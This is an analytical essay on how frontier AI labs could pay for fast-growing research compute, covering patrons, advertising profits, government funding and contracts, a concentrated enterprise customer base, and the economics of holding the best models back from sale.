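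A hedge fund can support a lab only up to a point. High-Flyer, which funds DeepSeek, managed roughly $8 billion when DeepSeek released R1. A fund of that size that charged 1 per cent a year and kept a fifth of profits would collect about $400 million in a year when its investments gained 20 per cent. That would pay for less than six days of Anthropic's research compute. DeepSeek trained its models cheaply. It put the cost of the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. DeepSeek is good evidence that a lab can get close to the frontier on a patron's money, but it doesn't show that a patron of this size could pay for research that needs tens of billions of dollars a year.

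### Old products in place of new ones

At today's scale, advertising profits can fund AI research without revenue from AI products. Meta has built a frontier lab with hardly any AI sales, and Alphabet could fund one without its cloud business. Their research still depends on products that billions of people use, but those products spread years ago. Meta's apps already have 3.64 billion daily users, so funding for its lab doesn't depend on firms first reorganising around AI.

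The older businesses limit how fast research can grow. In the past year Google's services grew 11 per cent and Meta's revenue 26 per cent, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A research programme that started at Anthropic's size and grew at that pace would be using the whole after-tax profit of any one of these companies' older businesses within about a year. The company could keep spending at that level indefinitely, but it could increase the spending only as fast as the older businesses grew, unless it borrowed or sold AI.

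Borrowing would let Meta keep increasing its spending for a little longer. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's capital expenditure nearly doubled in a year. Meta's operations are bringing in about $129 billion a year. If that grew 25 per cent a year while capital expenditure kept doubling from $140 billion, Meta would be short by about $120 billion in 2027 and $360 billion in 2028. It could probably borrow the first amount against its advertising business. For the second, lenders would want to know how much the data centres were going to earn, and Meta would face the questions about AI revenue that OpenAI faces now.

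A parent company can also move chips to research from other uses, which a lab with few chips outside research can't do on the same scale. If research used a fifth of a company's chips, doubling that share would double research compute with no new spending. Google would have to turn away cloud customers and Meta might have to run simpler advertising systems, so both would lose revenue. But a founder who believed a breakthrough was close could accept that loss for a year or two.

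## Whether governments could pay instead of customers

A government can raise more money than Google or Meta, and it doesn't have to earn it back. The United States has twice paid for an enormous crash programme whose product only the government wanted, first to build the atomic bomb and then to land people on the moon.

### What the bomb and the moon landings cost

TechRadar, citing Reuters, gives the total for the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Apollo's total comes from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The shares of national output come from Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* and from Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

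| Programme | Total cost in today's money | Share of US output in the peak year | Same share of output today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | about $36 billion | 0.4 per cent | $122 billion |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $309 billion | 0.4 per cent | $122 billion |
| All of NASA, 1960–73 | $584 billion | 0.8 per cent | $244 billion |

(Other estimates for Apollo are lower, partly because The Planetary Society counts more overheads and uses a price index for aerospace.)

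Private companies already spend more than this on AI. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by dev.ua, estimated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would spend $670 billion in 2026 alone, more than twice the cost of Apollo. A government that spent the same share of economic output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would add less than a fifth to that total.

For a single lab, $122 billion a year would still be a huge sum, about three times Anthropic's current compute bill. But if that bill kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass $122 billion in about ten months. A government willing to spend $1 trillion a year, roughly the American defence budget, could cover the bill for another year and a half.

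A government could also speed up research by ordering companies to share their chips. Berg and Ho estimate that spending on NASA's scale, with most of the country's AI chips in one project, could bring the largest training runs forward by about two years. Pooling the chips alone would account for about one year of that. The estimate assumes strong political support.

The Manhattan Project shows that a government will pay for secret research with no customers. It cost about fifteen times its original estimate, and in 1944 the leaders of Congress let the War Department spend almost without limit while knowing almost nothing about the work. But such support can end quickly. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and NASA requested no money for it in the 1974 financial year because the programme had met its goals.

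### Contracts for finished models

Most of what the American government pays AI labs today is for the use of their models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* describes two years of work on military, intelligence and office uses. A lab can spend its profit from such a contract on research, but even the full $200 million would pay for less than three days of Anthropic's research compute.

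Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched for AI contracts that federal agencies signed between September 2023 and March 2026. The agencies had committed $7.2 billion, less than Anthropic's compute bill for a single quarter. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, nearly all of it from the Pentagon, but most of that depends on orders that agencies haven't placed yet. If the full $91.8 billion went to AI labs over five years, they would receive about $18 billion a year. Anthropic alone sold almost that much in the third quarter of 2026. The search probably missed classified work.

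### Loans, guarantees and public computers

A loan guarantee can help a lab build data centres without the government paying anything at first. Suppose a lab wants to borrow $100 billion and lenders ask for 12 per cent interest. If the government promises to repay them should the lab fail, they might accept 5 per cent, which would save the lab $7 billion a year. The lab can use the data centres for research, but it will still need customers or investors later to repay the loan. Taxpayers pay only if the lab can't find enough of them.

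In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for AI chips. OpenAI then planned to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. After an outcry, Friar said that the company wasn't seeking a backstop, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that it neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place.

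OpenAI did want other help. In October 2025 it had asked the government to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The credit would be worth $35 billion on $100 billion of eligible spending.

In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. Loans like this make data centres easier to run, but they don't pay for chips.

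National computing programmes pay for research compute, though they usually divide it among many universities and companies. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The fund would cover about seven months of Anthropic's compute bill.

### Gulf funds and Chinese state money

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, can pay for research directly by buying shares in a lab, which can spend the money on whatever it likes. Even if Emirati investors had supplied all of the $11 billion that OpenAI had secured for its autumn funding round by early November, the money would have covered only about three months of the company's cash burn.

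Governments could afford much more. In a staff memo leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei estimated that the Middle East could supply $100 billion or more, and argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. A hundred billion dollars would pay for Anthropic's present research compute for nearly four years, or for about sixteen months if the cost grew fourfold a year.

Sovereign funds generally want a profit. They may wait longer than other investors, or accept a lower return if the lab builds data centres in their country, but weak sales would worry them too.

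China's government supports AI mainly through chipmaking. A state fund for the chip industry, which pays for factories and equipment, raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in 2024. A 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) fund for AI companies followed in 2025. Some local governments also subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips, which cuts the cost of both research and serving customers.

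Chinese cities have invested in labs as well. In March 2025, Z.ai raised about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in deals led by state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. That was more than Z.ai spent on research compute in the first half of the year. Public money can therefore replace customers at a small lab, though the same amount would last three and a half days at Anthropic's rate of spending.

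Chinese support has not matched American private money. China spends about 0.4 per cent of its output on data centres, while the United States spends about 2 per cent of its on AI, according to Roeloffs's *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*. American limits on chip exports explain part of the gap.

### Giving the state a share

In 2026 American politicians and labs discussed public ownership, but mostly in forms that would bring the labs no money. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $43 billion at its March valuation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company would donate the shares to a public wealth fund. As of July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a similar stake, according to PYMNTS's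 *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the government half of the shares in the largest AI companies. Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026), which opposes the bill, describes it as a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares. The tax wouldn't fund research either, and it might make private investors less willing to do so.

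A donated stake could still help a lab indirectly. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, suspects that companies offer shares because they expect to receive favourable policies worth more than the shares. A government that owned part of OpenAI would also lose money if the company failed, so it would have some reason to rescue it.

### A proposal to nationalise failing labs

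In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, because their staff and products are useful to the public. Schneier and Sanders doubt that either company can earn a lasting profit. Like Narayanan and Kapur, they think that similar and free models push prices down. They add that models lose their value within months and that customers are learning to use fewer tokens.

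Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Its research and product development would become something like a national laboratory under Congress, while local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated fees, as they do for water. Users would therefore still pay for inference, and taxpayers would mainly pay for research. They point out that Congress already manages about $200 billion of research and development. Anthropic's research compute alone would take 13 per cent of that.

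This would keep the labs running through a weak market, but it would probably slow their research. Schneier and Sanders want to replace competing training runs with limited training, set according to its public costs and benefits, and they reject the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. They would also cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels, and many researchers might leave for Google or Meta, which could still pay them more.

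Readers of Schneier's blog objected that someone would buy a failed lab's pieces without public help. One pointed to a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion, and several didn't trust the present government to run AI for the public good. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes public ownership in general, arguing that it would replace competition and decentralised experiments with government control.

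Investors haven't stopped funding the labs so far. Three months after the essay appeared, Anthropic raised almost $118 billion. If investors do stop funding the labs, buyers might well want the existing models and chips, but that wouldn't guarantee money for the next generation of research.

### How the Pentagon dropped Anthropic

A lab that relies on a government can lose its funding for political reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes one such dispute, based on a court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

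President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). It had also signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

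Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August, a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

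Anthropic warned that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars (MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*). Some of that risk came from other companies, such as Figma, a design-software firm that built features on Claude and told investors that the dispute could hurt its own sales to the government (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)).

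Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, so losing it made almost no difference to research. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms because it had many other customers. A lab that depended on the Pentagon for most of its money would have had to accept them or find tens of billions of dollars elsewhere within months.

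### The case for a closed national project

The national-security argument for state funding rests on AI's military value. If a model could design weapons or break into an enemy's networks better than any human team, a government would want it before its rivals had it, and would worry that foreign spies could steal it from a private company. The government might therefore move the research to a secure site and pay for it without selling anything.

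In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo program as a model because it drew on the whole of society.

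The government has started no such project since. It has bought access to finished models and fought over the terms, while private investors have paid for the research. The government can therefore use powerful AI without funding the training, and Congress has little reason to spend $100 billion a year on the same work as long as investors keep paying.

Sacks argued against a bailout on the grounds that other American companies would replace a failed lab, but that doesn't apply in a slump where the whole industry runs out of money at once. With China still investing, Congress might then decide to pay. It has moved fast when it felt threatened before, funding Apollo in 1961 within months of the first Soviet crewed spaceflight. OpenAI could probably survive a delay of that length on its savings, and Anthropic almost certainly could, but neither could count on Congress to pay for research that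 keeps growing fourfold a year.

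## Whether a few high-paying industries bring in enough revenue

A lab that can't count on Congress for funding may be able to fund its research through a few rich customers instead. That would contradict the fourth step of the funding link, which holds that sales large enough to pay for frontier research require broad adoption. Anthropic is the best test of this step because it sells mainly to businesses and has disclosed how much its largest customers spend.

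### Who pays Anthropic

In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000. More than 1,900 of them paid over $1 million and about 250 paid over $10 million, according to Rijo. Multiplying the number of customers in each band by the lowest amount they could have paid, then adding the results, gives a minimum for what the whole group paid.

| Spending per customer over the year | Customers | Minimum total |
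|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | 10,000 | $1.0 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,650 | $1.65 billion |
| More than $10 million | 250 | $2.5 billion |
| All three bands | 11,900 | about $5.2 billion |

Sacra reports that the group paid $26.1 billion, five times the minimum. Much of the difference comes from the five largest customers, which provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. Each counts for $10 million in the minimum, but they paid an average of about $1.7 billion. The other large customers averaged around $1.5 million.

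Over the year, 12,000 large customers provided 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones provided the rest, at roughly $230 each. If the split was the same in the third quarter, the large customers were paying about $50 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill of $39.5 billion. With staff and other costs included, their payments would still have covered nearly all of Anthropic's spending, and Anthropic would also have saved money by not serving the smaller customers.

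Most of the recent growth also came from existing customers spending more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all customers, existing customers account for roughly 70 per cent of the growth.

This suggests that Anthropic could increase its revenue a great deal without finding many new customers. It needs about $200 billion a year to cover the compute contracts it has signed for the end of the decade. Its present large customers would provide that if they spent four times as much as they did in the third quarter. At their present level of spending, Anthropic would need about 48,000 of them. Anthropic expects to need both more customers and more spending from each. In its prospectus, which Kahn quotes, it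 warns that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

### How easily the large customers could leave

Relying on few customers makes a lab's research budget less secure. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, less than it sells in a quarter. Kahn reports that the company is trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

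Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. Two customers each provided 12 per cent of its revenue in 2025, but none provided more than 10 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest customers' share of revenue fell from about 29 per cent in the first half of 2026 to 21 per cent in the third quarter. Losing all five would still cost Anthropic about $14 billion a year, more than half of what it spends on research compute.

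Anthropic competes with some of its customers, which gives them a reason to leave. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude alongside other models, has built its own model on top of a freely available Chinese one.

Large customers could also cut their spending at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies pushing back against the cost of AI, and suggests that this would affect Anthropic more than other labs because it depends heavily on business customers. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47 per cent in the quarter after that report, but a recession could quickly shrink companies' budgets.

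### How much of the revenue comes from coding

Software engineering is the largest single use of Claude among Anthropic's customers, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Its share of revenue is less clear. PitchBook (2026) put the recurring revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion and treated the company's dependence on coding as a risk. Anthropic announced the same figure in February, when its total run-rate revenue was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18 per cent of that total.

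That leaves out coding tools that other companies build on Claude. QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) cites an earlier report that two customers provided about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $4 billion. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but nobody has confirmed it. If the guess is right, two coding tools provided about 30 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at that point, and coding as a whole may have provided more than half.

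A short list of customers can be misleading, because a coding tool counts as one customer of Anthropic however many programmers pay for it. Some of the revenue that seems to come from a few firms may therefore come from many people, all in the same line of work.

### How little of the economy this takes

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of American economic output. Some of its customers are abroad, so the American share is lower. Adding OpenAI's revenue brings the total to about 0.35 per cent. A leading lab has therefore been able to pay for its research with a very small part of what the economy spends.

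Revenue measures how much customers spend, which can differ greatly from how many people use AI. Every office worker in a country could use a cheap chatbot without its maker's revenue reaching 0.2 per cent of output.

The share would not stay small if compute bills kept growing fourfold a year. If compute still cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic's sales would have to reach about 0.9 per cent of American output after one year, 3.6 per cent after two and 14 per cent after three. A few industries could plausibly provide the first amount, but they could not provide the last, which is more than $4 trillion.

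### OpenAI's much larger audience

OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic but earns less from them. Its revenue comes to about $40 a year for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. Consumers pay less than that on average, because the figure includes sales to businesses.

The ads OpenAI is testing could raise the figure. Meta earns about $69 a year in advertising revenue per daily user. If OpenAI earned as much from each of a billion weekly users, it would take in another $69 billion a year, about half of what it plans to spend in 2027. This estimate is generous, since many of those users open ChatGPT less than once a day and some pay for plans without ads.

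Anthropic, by contrast, has publicly promised to keep Claude free of ads, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign that it intends to sell them. Advertising only brings in large sums from a huge audience, so the fourth step of the funding link fits an advertising-funded lab well but Anthropic badly.

### What four industries could pay

The most a lab can earn from an industry depends on how much that industry spends on work that AI could do. Software is the largest obvious candidate. The United States had about 1.9 million software developers and testers in 2024, with median pay of about $131,000, so their combined pay was roughly $250 billion a year. If the world has 30 million professional programmers who cost their employers an average of $50,000 a year, the worldwide total is $1.5 trillion.

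Drug companies spend roughly $300 billion a year on research. The research firm Gartner forecast that organisations would spend $240 billion on computer security in 2026. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a forum essay, puts trading firms' yearly trading revenue at about $200 billion, without giving a source. The table shows what AI companies would earn if they took a fifth of each amount.

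| Work | Rough yearly spending or revenue | One-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $1.5 trillion | $300 billion |
| Drug research | $300 billion | $60 billion |
| Computer security | $240 billion | $48 billion |
| Trading | $200 billion | $40 billion |
| Total | about $2.2 trillion | about $450 billion |

The amounts overlap a little, because banks and security firms employ programmers too. A fifth is also only a guess. Price competition could push it down, but cheaper software might lead firms to buy so much more that AI companies would earn more than a fifth of today's spending.

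Anthropic needs about $200 billion a year to cover its contracts, and OpenAI forecasts revenue of $350 billion for 2030. Together that is $550 billion, or about a quarter of what the four industries spend. The industries could conceivably pay that much, but it is a large share of their spending, and Google and others would be competing for the same money.

If compute bills kept growing fourfold, they would soon exceed any such limit. Anthropic's bill alone would pass $450 billion in about 21 months. Even if Anthropic collected everything the four industries spend, its bill would match that revenue 14 months later.

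### The argument that most of the value lies elsewhere

In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in an Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that people overrate the economic importance of automating research. Research and development has directly accounted for only a small part of American productivity growth in recent decades. Research jobs also require many different skills, so AI that could fully do them could probably do much other work too. On this view, labs will earn most of their money by automating ordinary jobs across the economy.

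Anthropic makes a similar case to investors about where the money is. According to Parekh, the company values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and presents its opportunity as expanding that total. The four industries in the table spend about a twentieth as much.

But a lab only needs enough money to pay for research until the progress it is aiming for arrives, not most of the value. A limit on sales to a few industries therefore matters only if the lab reaches that limit before the progress arrives. Sales to programmers and a few other groups, together with savings, could be enough if decisive progress takes two years. Erdil and Barnett's argument becomes a serious problem for a lab with a narrow market if it takes five years and compute bills keep growing fast.

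### Labs that earn money from their own models

At the extreme, a lab would sell its models to nobody and instead use them to trade, develop drugs or run companies. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* predicts that labs will move in this direction because rivals catch up within 6 to 12 months by training on a model's answers, which leaves too little time to recover the model's cost by selling access.

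The essay's best argument is about trading. It rests on the assumption that the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. An advantage worth $10 billion to one firm would then be worth $5 billion in total to two firms, or $2.5 billion each. If a lab sold the same model to ten trading firms, the advantage would be worth only $1 billion in total, which the lab would have to split with them. The lab would make far more by keeping the model and trading on its own.

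Coding differs from trading because one company can fix its software without making another company's fixes less valuable. Labs therefore have good reason to sell coding agents widely and to keep financial trading models to themselves. Drug research falls in between, since many firms can use the same model but only the first can patent a given molecule.

Trading could pay for a large research programme for a while. The essay says that some firms make as much as $50 billion a year. That figure is high but plausible. Jane Street, one of the most successful firms, had net trading revenue of $20.5 billion in 2024. $50 billion a year would cover Anthropic's present research compute almost twice over. If the cost of that compute grew fourfold each year, it would exceed $50 billion in about six months and the whole trading industry's $200 billion in about a year and a half.

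The documented cases are much smaller:

- **Drugs.** Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to use DeepMind's methods for drug discovery, signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024. They paid $82.5 million upfront, a little more than one day of Anthropic's research compute, and promised up to about $2.9 billion if the work succeeds. Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, which could help it to develop drugs.
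- **Biology.** Sacra reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching biological data and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still unclear. They used 210 million tokens, which would cost at most about $10,500 at the list price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model. Anthropic has reported no significant revenue from such research.
- **Running a business.** In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, and the shop lost money. Models have improved greatly since, but this was an experiment and never a source of funds.
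- **Trading.** High-Flyer's trading profits paid for DeepSeek, but the fund earned them with its own systems before DeepSeek existed. The essay also mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence trades with its models, and offers no evidence for them.

No lab is known to pay for a significant part of its research this way. One reason may be that turning a finding into a product still takes laboratory work, trials and years of waiting, even when running the agents is cheap, as it was in the enzyme search. Trading would bring in money much faster, but a lab that succeeded at it would have good reason to keep it secret. The lack of public evidence is therefore weaker evidence against labs making money from trading than against their making it from drugs.

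### Whether one industry counts as diffusion

A defender of the funding link could answer that heavy use of AI by programmers is itself diffusion. This is true in one sense, because programmers had to change how they work, their employers had to approve the spending, and the software they write ends up in banks, hospitals and shops.

This argument keeps the link between sales and progress inside the labs, but drops the original claim that slow adoption across the economy holds that progress back. If revenue from programmers is enough, a hospital that takes ten years to approve an AI system doesn't slow the labs at all. Their budgets depend on what the fastest and richest adopters will pay, and surveys of how many firms use AI are a poor guide to that.

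Programmers may also be unusually easy to sell to, because they already work on computers, can often test an AI system's output within minutes, and need little permission to try a new tool. Anthropic is now trying to repeat its success in professions where mistakes are harder to spot. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC reportedly used it to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. If accountants and underwriters start spending as much as programmers do, Anthropic's revenue could keep growing for years while most households and small firms pay it nothing.

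## Selling older models while using the best ones internally

A lab that depends on sales can still keep its best model for internal use, as the fictional company OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The release gap is the time between a model's first use inside a lab and its general sale. Competition limits this gap, because customers can leave when a rival sells a better model.

### How long a lab can hold a model back

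Suppose that a lab is $L$ months ahead of its best rival, so the rival finishes an equally good model $L$ months later. The lab holds each model back for $h$ months, while the rival sells its models at once. When the lab's model finally goes on sale, its lead over the rival's product is

$$\text{market lead} = L - h$$

The lab has the best product on sale only while $h$ is less than $L$. Dario Amodei thinks that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so three months is a realistic lead today. At the start of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads its rivals by at most nine months.

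| Months held back | Market lead of a lab 3 months ahead | Market lead of a lab 9 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 3 | None | 6 months |
| 6 | 3 months behind | 3 months |
| 9 | 6 months behind | None |

A lab with a three-month lead can't keep a model to itself for long. If it holds the model back for two months, it has one month to sell it before a rival catches up. With a nine-month lead, it could use a model privately for six months and still launch it three months ahead of everyone else.

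The table slightly overstates how long a lab can hold models back, because products also age between launches. If a lab launches a new model every two months, its product is $h + 2$ months behind its internal frontier just before each launch. A lab three months ahead could therefore hold models back for only one month if it never wanted to fall behind. Anthropic launches models more often than every two months. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But these belong to different model lines, so a given customer doesn't get a better model every month.

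The limit also applies only to a lab acting alone. If the rival holds its own models back for $k$ months, the market lead becomes $L - h + k$. If both labs wait six months, the market lead is the same as if neither had waited, but their customers buy models that are six months older.

### What AI researchers expect labs to do

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier labs. They asked whether labs would sell models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected labs to sell them to the public, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. On a looser reading of all 25 interviews, 17 researchers expected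 companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

The reasons people gave are more useful than these numbers, which don't represent the opinion of the field. The researchers had invited 182 people, found some of them through recommendations, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

Twelve interviewees brought up competitive advantage. A lab can use a new model for its own research whether or not it sells the model, so it gains from waiting only by denying rivals access. If a model makes research 20 per cent faster, and rivals would have bought access and got the same benefit, holding it back for three months adds about 0.6 months to the lab's lead. If the model tripled the pace of research, as Agent-2 does for algorithms in *AI 2027*, the same delay would add six months, turning a three-month lead into a nine-month one.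 (This assumes that experiments and compute keep up, which they might not.) Secrecy is therefore much more valuable for a model that transforms research than for one that helps somewhat. A lab that expects a transformative model soon has a reason to accept poor sales for a while.

Six interviewees raised security concerns, including the risk that rivals would train their own models on a released model's answers. One expected labs to get around this by training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to train the cheaper models they sell. In the lead-time model, selling a cheaper version that is two months of progress behind the original shortens the lab's market lead by two months, even if the cheaper version goes on sale immediately.

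In one of the ten interviews where compute came up, a researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, or $10 of research for each dollar of compute. Anthropic earned a little over $5 in sales for each dollar of compute it used to serve customers in the first half of 2026. If both figures are right, its compute was worth about twice as much when used for research as when used to serve customers. But a lab would never have paid those salaries, so avoiding them doesn't give it money for chips, and it still needs the sales.

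Holding back the best model also frees only a modest amount of compute. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers altogether, its researchers would get at most 50 per cent more compute, equal to about three and a half months of growth at its recent rate. Holding back only the best model would free much less, because the lab would still have to serve customers using older models.

The most common argument on the other side was about money, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people think, because labs have to show investors growing revenue. Others expected a lab inside a large technology company to have more freedom, which fits with Google's and Meta's advertising income. A researcher at a frontier lab argued that labs know little about fields other than AI, so they gain more by selling to experts in those fields than by trying to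 do everything themselves.

### What waiting costs in sales

Anthropic's accounts seem to support the founder. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that models at most six months old bring in more than 80 per cent of the company's current revenue. This suggests that a lab that stopped launching models would soon depend on older ones, which bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

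But the figure is weaker evidence against long release gaps than it looks. Azhar presumably counts a model's age from its launch, so a model that Anthropic had used privately for six months would still count as new when it went on sale. The figure therefore shows that Anthropic needs a steady supply of launches, which a lab can maintain while selling models several months behind its best internal ones. Customers may also use new models simply because the lab recommends them, or because they signed up after the launch. New customers would push the share up at any company growing as fast as Anthropic, even if its customers were not especially demanding.

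Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of what a constant delay would cost. If all of its growth came from new models and it had launched every one of them three months later, it would have earned $11.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the same as it actually earned in the second, instead of $17.0 billion. The $5.4 billion difference is more than half of its compute bill for the quarter. The true cost could be lower, because customers also find new uses for models they already have, or higher, if customers left for a rival's better product.

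Waiting costs a lab less revenue when it is growing more slowly. Sacra's estimates put Anthropic's growth at about 23 per cent between July and the end of October. If that was three months' growth, a three-month delay would have cost 19 per cent of revenue, compared with 32 per cent in the example above. Anthropic also has about $250 billion in savings, so it could absorb losses of about $5 billion a quarter for years. A lab still trying to close its next funding round is far less able to absorb such losses.

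Customers also don't all leave as soon as a rival releases a better model. PitchBook puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months, but expects switching costs to last longer. Many firms have built Claude Code into their software testing and compliance systems, which they would have to change if they switched. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 partly support this, since revenue grew by 47 per cent even though its models compared badly with rivals' for part of the quarter. A lab could probably let $h$ exceed $L$ by a month or two without much damage, though it would also learn later how its model fails in customers' hands.

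### Models that labs have held back

Labs have held models back for months before. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 could do little to speed up AI research, so the delay gave OpenAI's researchers no great advantage.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test. Anthropic's research staff were using it in March 2026, when the company polled them about their output. In April Anthropic opened it to selected outsiders through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* reports 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, less than its average daily sales revenue that quarter.

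Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview for safety. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, and attackers could have used the same ability. In the first weeks of Glasswing, it found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, so many that fixing them became slower than finding them. UncoverAlpha accepts that the risk may be real but finds the restriction convenient, because Anthropic was already short of compute to serve its existing models. Safety and the compute shortage could both have played a part, since a lab that lacks the chips to sell a model widely gives up less by restricting it.

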